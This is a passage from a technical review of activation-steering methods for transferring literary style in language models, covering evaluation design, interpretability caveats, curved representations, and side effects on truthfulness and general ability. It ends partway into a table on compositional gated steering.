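Some of this comes from how the examples were made. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contain the concept, while the model to be steered wrote the ones that do not. A difference of means therefore includes the difference between the two models' writing styles, which confounds the concept with authorship. The examples with the concept also come from one genre (text, code or mathematics), while those without it come from all three. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports confounding from this sampling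 and corrects it in its own training data. It also notes that the concept is usually unrelated to the instruction, as when a model has to list minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* while bringing in online casinos. This mismatch should matter less for authorship, because an author's style can apply to any subject.

Later work has closed much of the gap. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) nearly tripled the score of sparse autoencoders by selecting features according to their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used supervised selection and labelling to bring sparse autoencoders close to LoRA.

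In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) present FLAS, a method that beat prompting on AxBench. A trained network takes a written description of the concept as input and moves each token's hidden state in three steps, and the direction can change at each step. On concepts absent from its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.762 for prompting. On Gemma-2-9B, the gap was much smaller, at 1.113 against 1.091. *MetaSteer* (2026) also reports higher AxBench scores than prompting.

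These results do not show that a fixed direction can perform as well as a prompt, because FLAS has 97.6 million trainable parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger, and it starts from a description in words, as a prompt does. In 2026, Xenos and colleagues found that prompting still outperformed simpler methods on AxBench. A steering method for authorship should therefore have to outperform a good prompt that includes examples of the author's prose.

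### Combining scores and choosing the strength

The rule for combining scores can decide which method wins. Taking style recognition and content preservation from the imitation experiment, the possible totals are:

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDITORS | 61.6 | 60.9 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4 | 55.4 | 19.5 | 10.8 |
| StyleTunedLM | 52.0 | 50.9 | 26.4 |

EDITORS ranks first under every rule for combining scores. GPT-4 beats StyleTunedLM only on the arithmetic mean, because its high obedience score makes up for its low style score there, but not under the harmonic mean or the product, which DRESS uses.

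When measures are multiplied together, a large proportional gain in one can outweigh a loss in another. In *StyleRemix*, Fisher, Hallinan and colleagues (2024) tried to disguise authors instead of imitating them, and multiplied the drop in a classifier's accuracy by scores for grammar and content. On scholarly texts, their best version scored 3.5 overall and rewriting by Llama-3-70B scored 1.4, although their version's grammar score was much lower, at 44.7 compared with 66.6. The accuracy drop was 11.5% for their version and 2.5% for Llama-3-70B, so neither method hid the authors well.

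Wang and colleagues average the style and content scores separately instead of combining them for each passage, so their tables do not show how often EDITORS produces a passage that succeeds at both, as a user would want. If, for example, 68% of passages followed the summary and 55% sounded like the author, the share that did both could be anywhere from 23% to 55%.

Another approach sets a minimum quality. Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect each method achieves while fluency and relevance both stay above 85%. This prevents a method from scoring well by producing gibberish, but it gives no credit for quality above the threshold. They therefore checked other thresholds, and Contrastive Covariance Steering still had the strongest effect.

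Most steering methods also need a strength setting, and how researchers choose it affects the comparison. Wu and colleagues tried 14 values for every concept, picked the one that scored best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half. This avoids testing on the tuning data, but a user with a new concept has no tuning data. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) therefore tests each method at one fixed setting. Jin and colleagues likewise used a single strength for all concepts, which makes FLAS's result more convincing.

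### Model judges and human readers

How far a model's ratings can be trusted depends on what it is asked to rate. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.58 between the AxBench judge's ratings and people's, about the same as the 0.57 between the people themselves, but this check involved only five participants with 30 answers each. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 on 432 answers. The correlation was highest for the most specific concepts, at 0.95, and lower for broader ones, so it may also be lower for an author's style, which is a very broad concept.

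Judges can also err consistently in one direction. For *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the researchers rated 1,200 steered texts without knowing their origin. In 176 cases, the judge rated the text as strongly related to the instruction, but the researchers rated it as only weakly related. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two judges' fluency ratings of news summaries agreed with experts' less often than chance. All the summaries were in lower case, and the instructions told the judges to look for formatting problems. Old spellings in an imitation of Shakespeare could mislead a judge in the same way.

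Rankings of methods are more reliable than individual ratings. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), the main method's gain was almost the same with DeepSeek as the judge (15.25%) as with GPT-4o (15.42%). But the two judges' agreement beyond chance on single comparisons was only 0.38, where 1 is perfect, and rewording the instructions changed the verdicts about as much as switching judges did.

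The human study by Xenos and colleagues supported their judge's ranking, but it covered concepts, not authorship. Wang and colleagues report no human ratings and acknowledge that automatic evaluators may miss what an expert would notice. Readers who know Garland's novels could try to tell real passages from imitations on the same subject. The paper does not test any classifier on this task.

### Controls for a convincing claim

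A convincing claim that a subspace edit transfers an author's style would need several controls:

- **The same training without the edit.** For EDITORS this means k = 0, and a second run that removes random directions. For a steering vector, it means using another author's vector of the same length.
- **Real passages as a reference.** Unseen passages by the author should go through every classifier and overlap measure at the same length as the imitations.
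- **Independent evaluators.** The classifiers should train on books that the generator has not seen, and they should first prove themselves on texts with shared content, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.
- **A joint success rate.** This is the share of passages that sound like the author, tell the requested story, read fluently and copy nothing substantial.
- **Equal tuning.** Every baseline, including a prompt for a current model, should get the same effort on data that the final test does not use.
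- **Uncertainty over authors and summaries.** The small error margins in the imitation experiment describe repeated runs with the same 30 authors and seven summaries. Resampling both would show whether the lead is likely to hold for an eighth summary or a thirty-first author.

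## What the edits change inside the model

An edit could pass all these tests and still work differently from how its designers think. Three claims are easy to confuse: that the edited subspace encodes the attribute, that the model uses this subspace when it produces the attribute, and that the edited hidden state resembles one the model could have reached without the edit. An edit can make a model write "thou" by acting through a part of the hidden state that normally has no effect, or by putting the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce.

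### Do the subspaces hold style and content?

Ma and colleagues randomly picked one of the heads that DRESS edits and projected its activations for stylised and ordinary answers onto the head's top two directions, and then onto the first two directions that DRESS discards. The two styles had clearly different distributions along the top directions and nearly identical ones along the discarded directions. Ma and colleagues conclude that DRESS isolates style from meaning.

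The plots don't support a claim that strong. SVD ranks directions by how far apart the paired activations lie, so some overlap along the later ones is almost inevitable. For N pairs, the gap between the two styles' averages along vᵢ is at most σᵢ/√N, because an average can't exceed the root mean square of the same numbers. Where σᵢ is small, the averages must be close together, whatever vᵢ represents. The plots also compare only the two styles, so they can't show whether the subspace holds content too. A plot by topic would show that it does if, for example, answers about kings and answers about holidays separated along the top two directions.

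Ma and colleagues also compared the accuracy of their probes across layers. No layer stood out on average, but within each layer some heads separated the styles much better than others. They suggest that shallow layers model style as part of relating words to one another, and that deeper layers model it as part of generating text. A simpler explanation is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so anything an early layer extracts stays available to later heads unless something overwrites it. Old spellings such as "haue" are already present in the tokens before the first layer, so probes can be accurate in a late layer even if that layer does nothing with style. Heads that separate styles aren't necessarily dedicated to style either. Some also carry information about truthfulness, and StyliTruth addresses this overlap.

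EDITORS relies on its subspace holding content, and Wang and colleagues tested this with factual questions. For each passage, GPT-4o mini wrote one question that had to be answerable by copying a statement from the neutral facts. Four versions of each language model answered: the base model, the content adapter, the warm-up adapter and the final adapter, which is trained with the content directions removed. For all four language models, the content adapter did best, and the final adapter did slightly worse than the warm-up adapter.

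Wang and colleagues take the content adapter's score as confirmation that SVD captures the main content signal, but this adapter was trained on the same facts GPT-4o mini used to write the questions, so it should do well whichever directions it uses. A better test would remove the top k directions from the content adapter's own input and measure how far its score falls. The final adapter's small drop in score could mean that removal blocks some content. It could also be ordinary forgetting, because that adapter trained for longer on a task where the only correct output is an author's name.

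The Llama-based EDITORS classifier can also identify some authors from the neutral facts alone (see section 6). The table shows the percentage of texts it attributed correctly on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Neutral facts | Original passages | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT50 | 52.80 | 80.40 | 2.0 |
| Blogs50 | 33.67 | 83.80 | 2.0 |
| Gutenberg30 | 27.17 | 82.33 | 3.3 |

On news, the classifier keeps about two thirds of its accuracy when given only the facts, presumably because journalists cover the same companies repeatedly. The classifier was trained on full passages, so one trained on the facts would probably do better.

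The content adapter learned from the same kind of facts, so some of the directions that help to predict them may also distinguish authors, and removing these directions may discard useful evidence of authorship. Removing the content directions still leaves enough content for the classifier to identify more than half of the journalists from facts.

A small experiment could test the mechanism directly by scoring a plainly fine-tuned model on the facts. If removal makes the model rely less on content, the fine-tuned model should score higher than EDITORS on the facts, even though it scores lower on the passages. Wang and colleagues report fact scores only for EDITORS.

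### An edit through a dormant pathway

Projections and probes describe the hidden states but don't show whether the model uses a direction. To test that, researchers often run the model on two inputs and copy the component along the direction from one hidden state into the other. If the output changes to match the input the component came from, this suggests that the model reads the attribute from that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that this inference can be wrong.

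Suppose the hidden state is (x, 0), where x is 1 for Shakespearean text and −1 for modern text, and the output equals the second coordinate. The second coordinate is 0 for every natural input, so x has no influence on the output. Along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the Shakespearean state has coordinate 1/√2 and the modern state has −1/√2. Copying the Shakespearean component into the modern state adds (2/√2)v = (1, 1), which turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, so v appears to carry style to the output.

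The direction v mixes (1, 0), which holds x but has no effect on the output, with (0, 1), which affects the output but never varies in natural text. Makelov and colleagues call a pathway like the second one dormant. Copying along v uses the difference in x to write into the dormant coordinate.

Two checks expose the illusion. Copying the entire Shakespearean state gives (1, 0), which leaves the output at 0. Copying only along (0, 1), the part of v that affects the output, also changes nothing because both states are 0 there. Makelov and colleagues used a check like the second on GPT-2 small, with sentences in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. The effect of a direction in a perceptron layer mostly disappeared, while the effect of one in the residual stream remained.

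In a reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion. They also argued that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Suppose the natural states in the example are (x, x/2) instead, so the output does depend on x. Copying along v from x = 1 into x = −1 then gives (0.5, 1), which raises the output by 1.5, from −0.5 to 1. Copying the whole state would raise it by only 1. The direction v exaggerates a real effect, and whether that makes it an illusion is a matter of degree.

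This problem affects some edits more than others. In the first version of the example, the difference between the two averages is (2, 0), which leaves the dormant coordinate unchanged, so adding it would do nothing. An edit trained by gradient descent, such as LoReFT, could easily end up using the dormant coordinate, because training rewards anything that changes the output in the right way. This matters if one wants to infer from the edit where the model keeps style, but hardly matters if one only wants Shakespearean answers.

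Removal can mislead in the same way. Subtracting the projection onto v from (x, 0) leaves (x/2, −x/2), which makes the output depend on x when it did not before. EDITORS trains its adapter on the altered inputs, so the adapter can compensate for such side effects. But a change in accuracy after removing a direction does not by itself show that the original model used that direction.

### Following the letter instead of the meaning

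Steering experiments can also measure the wrong thing because of the answer format. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), four language models judged whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting by answering A, B or C respectively. Gao and colleagues computed steering vectors as the differences between average activations for pairs of these classes just before the answer, then kept the vectors fixed while reassigning the letters. If A now means "expected", a vector that promotes this meaning should favour A, whereas one that promotes the original letter will still favour C.

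The table shows how much the vectors shifted the models' preference towards the original letter and towards the intended meaning. The values are differences in log-likelihood, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A, B and C | Towards the original letter | Towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
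| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |

Over the five new assignments of letters to meanings, the shift towards the original letter averages 3.39 and the shift towards the meaning only 0.29. The vectors look very successful with the original assignment, where letter and meaning coincide. Changing the order of the answers on the page showed that their position was not the cause. Replacing the letters with X, Y and Z or with numbers weakened the effect without eliminating it, so the vectors partly encode being the first, second or third label in a series.

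Gao and colleagues then located the part of the vector responsible for the letter effect. For each training question, they computed the gradient of the difference between two letters' scores, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden state shifts the preference between the letters fastest. An SVD of these gradients gave a subspace of at most 16 directions. The vector's projection onto this subspace had 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector produced 1.0%. The models followed the meaning no better after the projection was removed, so the remainder was not a clean vector for the meaning.

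The effect depends on the model and the task. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter when Gao and colleagues varied letters, labels and row order together. On Social Chemistry 101, where the labels are bad, OK and good, the vectors followed the meaning more than the letter under all five new assignments. Vectors computed at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options, had almost no letter effect.

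Multiple-choice results also did not predict the models' open-ended answers. A published vector for refusal greatly increased two Llama 2 models' preference for the refusing option, but did not make them refuse more in open-ended answers. A vector for sycophancy made open-ended answers more sycophantic without raising the multiple-choice score.

Imitation methods are safer in this respect because their users judge free text. But DRESS also takes its vectors from only the last token of a finished answer, so the vectors could reflect how Shakespeare's characters and GPT-4 end their sentences.

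A vector with the right effect may not be the only one. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, then (5, 1) and (−5, 1) change it equally, although they point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.92). Gao and colleagues cite Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) on this problem, known as non-identifiability.

It offers another explanation for why the computed and predicted author vectors in Popp and colleagues' work were nearly perpendicular but worked equally well. The two vectors might share a small effective component, but it would have to be very small. If it made up 15.4% of each vector's squared length and the rest were perpendicular, the cosine between the vectors would be 0.154, whereas Popp and colleagues found averages slightly below zero.

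### Straight paths across curved spaces

Adding increasing amounts of a vector moves a hidden state along a straight line, which leaves the natural states if they lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) measured how the output changes along such a line. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the hidden states at layer 28 for each correct answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week. A smooth curve through these averages approximates the natural states, and a second curve does the same for the model's output probabilities.

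They then moved the hidden state from one day to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the curve. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight paths it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of the path unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

Geometry explains much of this. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight path from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, and not much closer to Wednesday than to Sunday.

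Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural each path was by adding up the distances between its outputs and the curve of natural outputs. They also tested whether distances between hidden states, measured either along a curve through the hidden states or in a straight line, predict distances between outputs.

| Task | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight across |
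|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The straight paths deviated nearly three times as much on average. In a reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues fixed a natural sequence of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it. The states they found followed the curve better than a straight line does. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 against 0.42. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the model's answers, because the search optimised only the outputs.

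However, both paths start and end at the same averages, so an edit that turns Tuesday into Friday can take the straight one. The choice of path matters only if the edit stops partway or overshoots. DRESS may well overshoot, since its strength is three times the average difference. Wurgaft and colleagues also limit their conclusions to simple domains and next-token outputs, and mention refusal and sycophancy as untested cases. An author's style is harder still, because authors have no natural order as the days of the week do.

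Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found that moving hidden states in a straight line can change a second property along with the intended one. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the hidden states for different means lay on a curve. They moved states for a mean of 300 halfway towards those for 700 by adding half the difference between the average states for the two means. This raised the mean of the predictions, as intended, but also increased their spread far beyond 100. Moving the states along the curve instead kept the spread much closer to its original value.

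An even mixture of the two distributions has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. The straight edit may have produced something like this mixture instead of a belief in 500. The stylistic equivalent would be a passage that alternates between Shakespearean and modern phrases when the user wanted a style in between.

The model can also produce a wide spread without being edited, though. When the numbers in the list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the model adjusted its mean quickly, but its predictions stayed too widely spread for about 300 tokens. An edited output can therefore be wrong for the intended target and still resemble what the model produces when the evidence conflicts.

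Despite the curvature, linear classifiers could identify the mean from the hidden states, with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues therefore used a family of probes, each suited to one stretch of the curve, and blended them to get a steering direction that changes along the way. This preserved the spread between about 300 and 500, but not all the way to 700. High probe accuracy at two points therefore doesn't guarantee that one direction works everywhere between them.

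Deflation in EDITORS sets every content coordinate to exactly zero, which may not be a normal value. If a coordinate ranges from 4 to 6 in natural text, setting it to zero produces a state that no natural text would produce. Setting it to its average of 5 would remove the same differences between passages and stay within the natural range. LEACE preserves the overall average. Wang and colleagues do not report how far their deflated states lie from natural ones.

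### What a flexible edit learns to do

FLAS, the flow-based method of Jin and colleagues from section 6, is more flexible than any fixed vector because it moves each hidden state in several steps. In a version with ten steps, the paths for different concepts started in a shared direction, bent sharply and then separated. At the larger strengths, the later steps had cosines above 0.7 with one another but below 0.25 with the early ones. Different tokens also received different edits. The total displacements of two tokens had an average cosine of 0.294, compared with 1 for a fixed vector.

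The shared start resembles the general shift towards literary prose in LITERARYBIGFIVE, although FLAS deals with concepts rather than authors. It may also be partly a product of training, because the objective penalises similarity between different concepts only in the final step. This would encourage paths that start out alike and bend apart at the end. Examining the paths of a model trained without the penalty would show how much the penalty contributes.

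The bend is also weaker evidence about the model's geometry than the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues. FLAS passes only the final state to the next layer, so the intermediate points are steps in a calculation and need not resemble natural hidden states. Only the total displacement affects the model, and it varies with the token and changes direction as the strength increases.

Using several steps improves the results. On the AxBench score from section 6, a single step reached 0.837, two steps 0.970, three steps 1.015 and ten steps 1.020. Three steps also use three times as much computation as one. Jin and colleagues found no benefit from stacking more network blocks within each of the three steps, but comparing the three-step version with a single step of three blocks would be fairer. The one-step version still outperformed prompting, which scored 0.762, but its lead was only about 30%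 of the three-step version's.

### What a prompt does to the hidden states

A prompt also changes hidden states, and its effect is a natural standard for an edit to match. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model answer under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic. They then ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and took the difference between the two sets of hidden states. Because the answer is identical in both runs, the difference at each token is the effect of the instruction.

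The prompt moved the hidden states of some tokens a long way and barely moved others, whereas a steering vector moves them all equally. Heyman and Vandeputte calculated the error for each token by dividing the size of the difference between the two effects by the size of the prompt's effect. Making no edit gives an error of 1. If the prompt moves one token by 4 and another by 0.5, and a steering vector moves both by 2 in the same direction, the errors are 0.5 and 3. Their average is 1.75, so by this measure the steering vector is worse than no edit.

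Editing a single layer produced an error above 1 at that layer, but the error fell below 1 in later layers. The later layers evidently reduce the mismatch, perhaps because they respond to the added vector at some tokens and not at others.

Heyman and Vandeputte also built an edit that imitates the prompt more closely:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

The direction z is the same for all tokens, but the number max(0, w·h + b) depends on the hidden state, so the edit can skip a token entirely. Training adjusts w, b and z to reproduce the hidden states that the prompt creates. The next table compares this edit with fixed vectors. All the trained edits in it learned to reproduce the prompt's hidden states. Trait scores are averages for three undesirable traits, including sycophancy, at the edit strength where answers are as coherent as with a prompt.

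| Edit | Traits, Llama-3.2-3B | Traits, Llama-3.1-8B | Traits, Qwen2.5-7B | AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | AxBench, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Trained fixed vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
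| Strength varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Varying the edit strength by token helps considerably with traits when the edit is confined to one layer. When the edit covers all layers, varying the strength makes a small difference for traits and a somewhat larger one on AxBench, where the edits with varying strength beat the prompt on both models.

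Editing one direction per layer was not always enough. For several formatting instructions, training barely reduced the mismatch with the prompt's hidden states. Without a prompt, the best of these edits made Gemma-2-9B follow 71.9% of such instructions, compared with 85.7% with one. Some of the instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single edit for "sections" cannot specify.

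### The case for linear edits

The best argument for simple vectors in the table is that, on traits, fixed vectors at all layers did better than a prompt for two of the three models. Heyman and Vandeputte found that these vectors also reproduced the prompt's hidden states quite well. The edit is constant, but the nonlinear layers between additions can redistribute its effect among tokens, so an edit that is linear at each layer can have a nonlinear effect on the whole model. Even the more flexible version keeps a single direction per layer and varies only how far the hidden state moves along it.

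Straight-line edits also stay closer to a curve when the move is short, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough distance. On the circle of weekdays, the midpoint between neighbouring days lies at 90% of the radius, while the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday lies at 22%. Small changes of style may be safe for the same reason, even if a move from modern English to Shakespeare is not.

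Curved edits also need information that is often missing. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the days and could generate as many questions about each as they liked. With 40 pairs of sentences and only two styles, one can estimate the difference between the averages, but not the path of a curve between them. The trained vectors require a prompt that already produces the desired behaviour. Such a prompt is easy to write for sycophancy but harder for Hamlin Garland's style, given how seldom classifiers recognised GPT-4's prompted imitations.

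None of these studies establishes whether the hidden states for literary style are curved. Period style would be a good test case because periods can be ordered by date, while authors have no natural order. One could average the hidden states for prose from each half-century between 1600 and 2000, controlling for topic and spelling, and then move a modern passage halfway towards 1600. If a straight path produced a mixture of "thou" and modern slang, while a path through the averages produced something like eighteenth-century prose, the hidden states for style would be curved like those for weekdays. If both paths produced the same prose, adding a vector would be enough to change the style.

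## Side effects on truthfulness, fluency and general ability

Shen and colleagues, who developed StyliTruth, found that models edited with DRESS made many factual errors. For example, when DRESS made Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat write like Shakespeare, the model named Sweden as the country with the most Nobel laureates. On a Chinese translation of TruthfulQA, the unedited model gave truthful and informative answers to 68.1% of questions, compared with 30.6% when DRESS made it write in the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

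Many of the lost answers evaded the question rather than stating something false. The model with DRESS answered a question about what the Emancipation Proclamation did by saying roughly that it was a long story and asking what the user thought. When asked whether Apple computers get viruses, it suggested going online first and worrying later. DRESS takes part of its style data from the novel's dialogue, so the edit may reproduce the characters' banter along with their vocabulary.

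### Where style and truth overlap

Shen and colleagues attribute this side effect to attention heads that encode both style and truthfulness. For each head, they computed the average difference between stylised and ordinary answers, and the average difference between truthful and untruthful ones. They then compared the absolute cosine between these two vectors in shared heads, which were among the most accurate for both style and truth probes, with that in the remaining heads. The cosine was larger in the shared heads (t = 2.71, p = 0.01, effect size 0.64 standard deviations).

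These figures come from the conference version. The preprint, *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), gives t = 2.7052 with p = 0.0011, but a two-sided test with that t cannot give a p-value below 0.0068, however large the sample.

The corrected test shows that the directions overlap, but it doesn't show that the overlap makes answers less truthful. Taking the absolute cosine removes the sign, and a style direction with a positive cosine would push the model towards truth. The way the heads were grouped may also explain part of the difference. In a head with little information about either attribute, both averages are mostly noise, and noise vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

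Shen and colleagues also found cosines near zero between the style vector of one head and the truth vector of another. They conclude that heads relevant to only one attribute need no correction. But each head has its own coordinate system, so corresponding entries in the two vectors are unrelated, and one would expect cosines near zero anyway. A meaningful comparison would first map both vectors into the residual stream with the heads' output matrices.

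### Truth directions with the style removed

In each shared head, StyliTruth finds K style directions by SVD, as DRESS does. It then subtracts each truth difference's projection onto the style subspace and applies SVD to the remainder, so the resulting truth directions are perpendicular to the style directions. During generation, it adds both edits to these heads. In heads relevant to only one attribute, it adds that attribute's edit without removing any projection.

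Removing the style direction from the truth direction changes only the truth edit. Suppose that a head has the style direction s = (1, 0) and the truth direction t = (−0.6, 0.8). Adding 5s lowers the activation's coordinate along t by 3. Removing s from t leaves (0, 0.8), so the truth edit can move the activation only along (0, 1). Moving it 3.75 in that direction raises the coordinate along t by 3, which offsets the loss, but the activation's first entry remains 5 higher than before the style edit. If t were (−1, 0), the removal would leave no truth direction, and the truth edit could not offset any of the loss in that head.

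StyliTruth therefore protects style from the truth edit, but the style edit can still reduce truthfulness. Removing truth directions from the style subspace instead would protect truthfulness better, but would probably weaken the style. Shen and colleagues do not report trying this.

They argue that the removal discards only about K/d of the truth information, where d is the dimension of the activations, and call this negligible. But their best setting is K = 64, and this model's heads have 128 dimensions, so by their estimate the removal discards about half of the truth information.

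At K = 128, the style subspace should fill the whole head, leaving no truth edit in the heads relevant to both style and truth. The model still gave truthful and informative answers to 41.7% of the Chinese questions, compared with 50.0% at K = 64. Much of StyliTruth's advantage over DRESS may therefore come from the heads relevant only to truth, where it leaves the truth edit intact.

### How much truthfulness comes back

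The table shows results on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The style product is the overall score from section 2. LM-Steer transforms the model's output embeddings, Vector Prompt turns a prompt into a steering vector, and contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a difference of averages. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Style product, Chinese | Truthful and informative, Chinese | Style product, Shakespeare | Truthful and informative, Shakespeare |
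|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.4 | 68.1 | – | – |
| LM-Steer | 1.4 | 59.7 | 6.2 | 23.6 |
| Vector Prompt | 15.3 | 22.2 | 18.3 | 8.3 |
| CAA | 10.0 | 29.2 | 12.1 | 13.9 |
| ITI | 7.7 | 9.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| DRESS | 10.5 | 30.6 | 20.4 | 33.3 |
| StyliTruth | 15.5 | 50.0 | 21.9 | 38.9 |

For the Chinese style, StyliTruth recovers about half of the truthfulness that DRESS loses. It also applies the style in fewer answers (91.3%, against 98.8% for DRESS), which may account for some of the recovery. The gain for Shakespeare is small. All the truthfulness scores in this experiment are multiples of 1/72, so the test probably had 72 questions, and StyliTruth answered four more of them well than DRESS did.

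Across four models with two styles each, StyliTruth beat DRESS all eight times, by 1.4 to 19.4 percentage points. However, StyliTruth learns its truth directions from TruthfulQA, which is also the source of the test questions, while DRESS receives no examples of truthful answers. StyliTruth without the removal is a fairer comparison because it has the same truth data as the full method. It scored 31.9% on the Chinese questions, with a style product of 11.0%. This is the best evidence that the removal helps, but it covers only one model and one style.

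StyliTruth does not fix every error. In one published sample, its output falsely states that medieval scholars generally thought the Earth was flat, while ITI's output is garbled but mentions a sphere.

### Keeping attention on the relevant tokens

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) studied a different kind of damage, to abilities such as arithmetic and finding a fact in a long text. An attention head computes a query q from the current token and a key kⱼ from each token j it can attend to. The score q·kⱼ/√d determines how much attention token j gets. Some methods steer by adding λr to the query, which adds λ(r·kⱼ)/√d to each score. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the attention weights unchanged, so the edit has an effect only when r·kⱼ differs between tokens.

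In a text of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 typically received 80% of a head's attention. Steering the query drew attention away from these tokens. In one arithmetic problem, the price of a pizza was missing according to the steered model's output, although it was in the prompt.

Making r perpendicular to all differences between keys would prevent this, but the edit would then have no effect. In practice, removing the directions behind just 20% of the variation in keys eliminated most of the steering.

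Luo and colleagues therefore remove less of r. Their method, SKOP, finds the main directions in which the keys of focus tokens differ from those of other tokens, and subtracts r's projection onto these directions. It does this only in the 20% of heads where r would disturb attention most.

For example, let two focus tokens have keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), and let a third, unimportant token have key (0, 0). Adding r = (−1, 2) to the query changes their scores by −1, −5 and 0, ignoring the factor √d, so the unimportant token's score rises relative to both focus tokens. The main direction of the differences between the focus keys and the unimportant key is (1, 0). Removing this direction from r leaves (0, 2), which changes the scores by 2, −2 and 0. The edit still shifts attention between the focus tokens, but on average their scores no longer fall relative to the third token's.

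The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Corrigibility is a judge's rating from 1 to 4 of how strongly answers show that behaviour. The last four columns are scores on tests of general ability. SADI adapts its steering vector to each input.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Corrigibility | Instructions (IFBench) | Science (ARC) | Common sense (HellaSwag) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
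| Unsteered | 46.1 | 1.94 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 75.2 |
| CAA | 76.8 | 2.79 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.0 |
| ITI | 66.8 | 2.60 | 10.5 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 20.6 |
| SADI | 75.9 | 2.49 | 15.5 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
| Query steering | 66.1 | 3.22 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 22.5 |
| SKOP | 65.9 | 3.19 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.6 |

SKOP keeps nearly all of query steering's effect and loses about 7% of average ability, while query steering loses more than half. The baselines look worse than they need to because Luo and colleagues chose each strength only for its effect on the target behaviour and applied ITI to every head instead of a selected few. But SKOP preserved ability much better than query steering across the whole range of strengths.

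SKOP's advantage over query steering persisted in long texts. With 16,000 tokens of context, the model found a hidden fact 97.8% of the time without steering, 88.2% with SKOP and 72.6% with query steering.

DRESS and StyliTruth edit a head's output after the head has computed its attention weights, so they can disturb attention only in later layers. Luo and colleagues leave edits outside the query to future work. EDITORS changes the inputs to the query and key matrices, but its adapter can adjust to the change during training.

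### Gates that adjust two edits together

A user may want several attributes at once, such as a formal answer in German. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, keep one fixed direction dᵢ per attribute at each layer and let the hidden state determine the strengths:

h′ = h + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂, with αᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

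Training adjusts only the gates, wᵢ and bᵢ. One can train each gate separately or train both with both edits active. The next table shows the average success over 126 language-behaviour pairs on nine models, and accuracy on general knowledge tests for two of the models.

| Method | Both attributes and relevance | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
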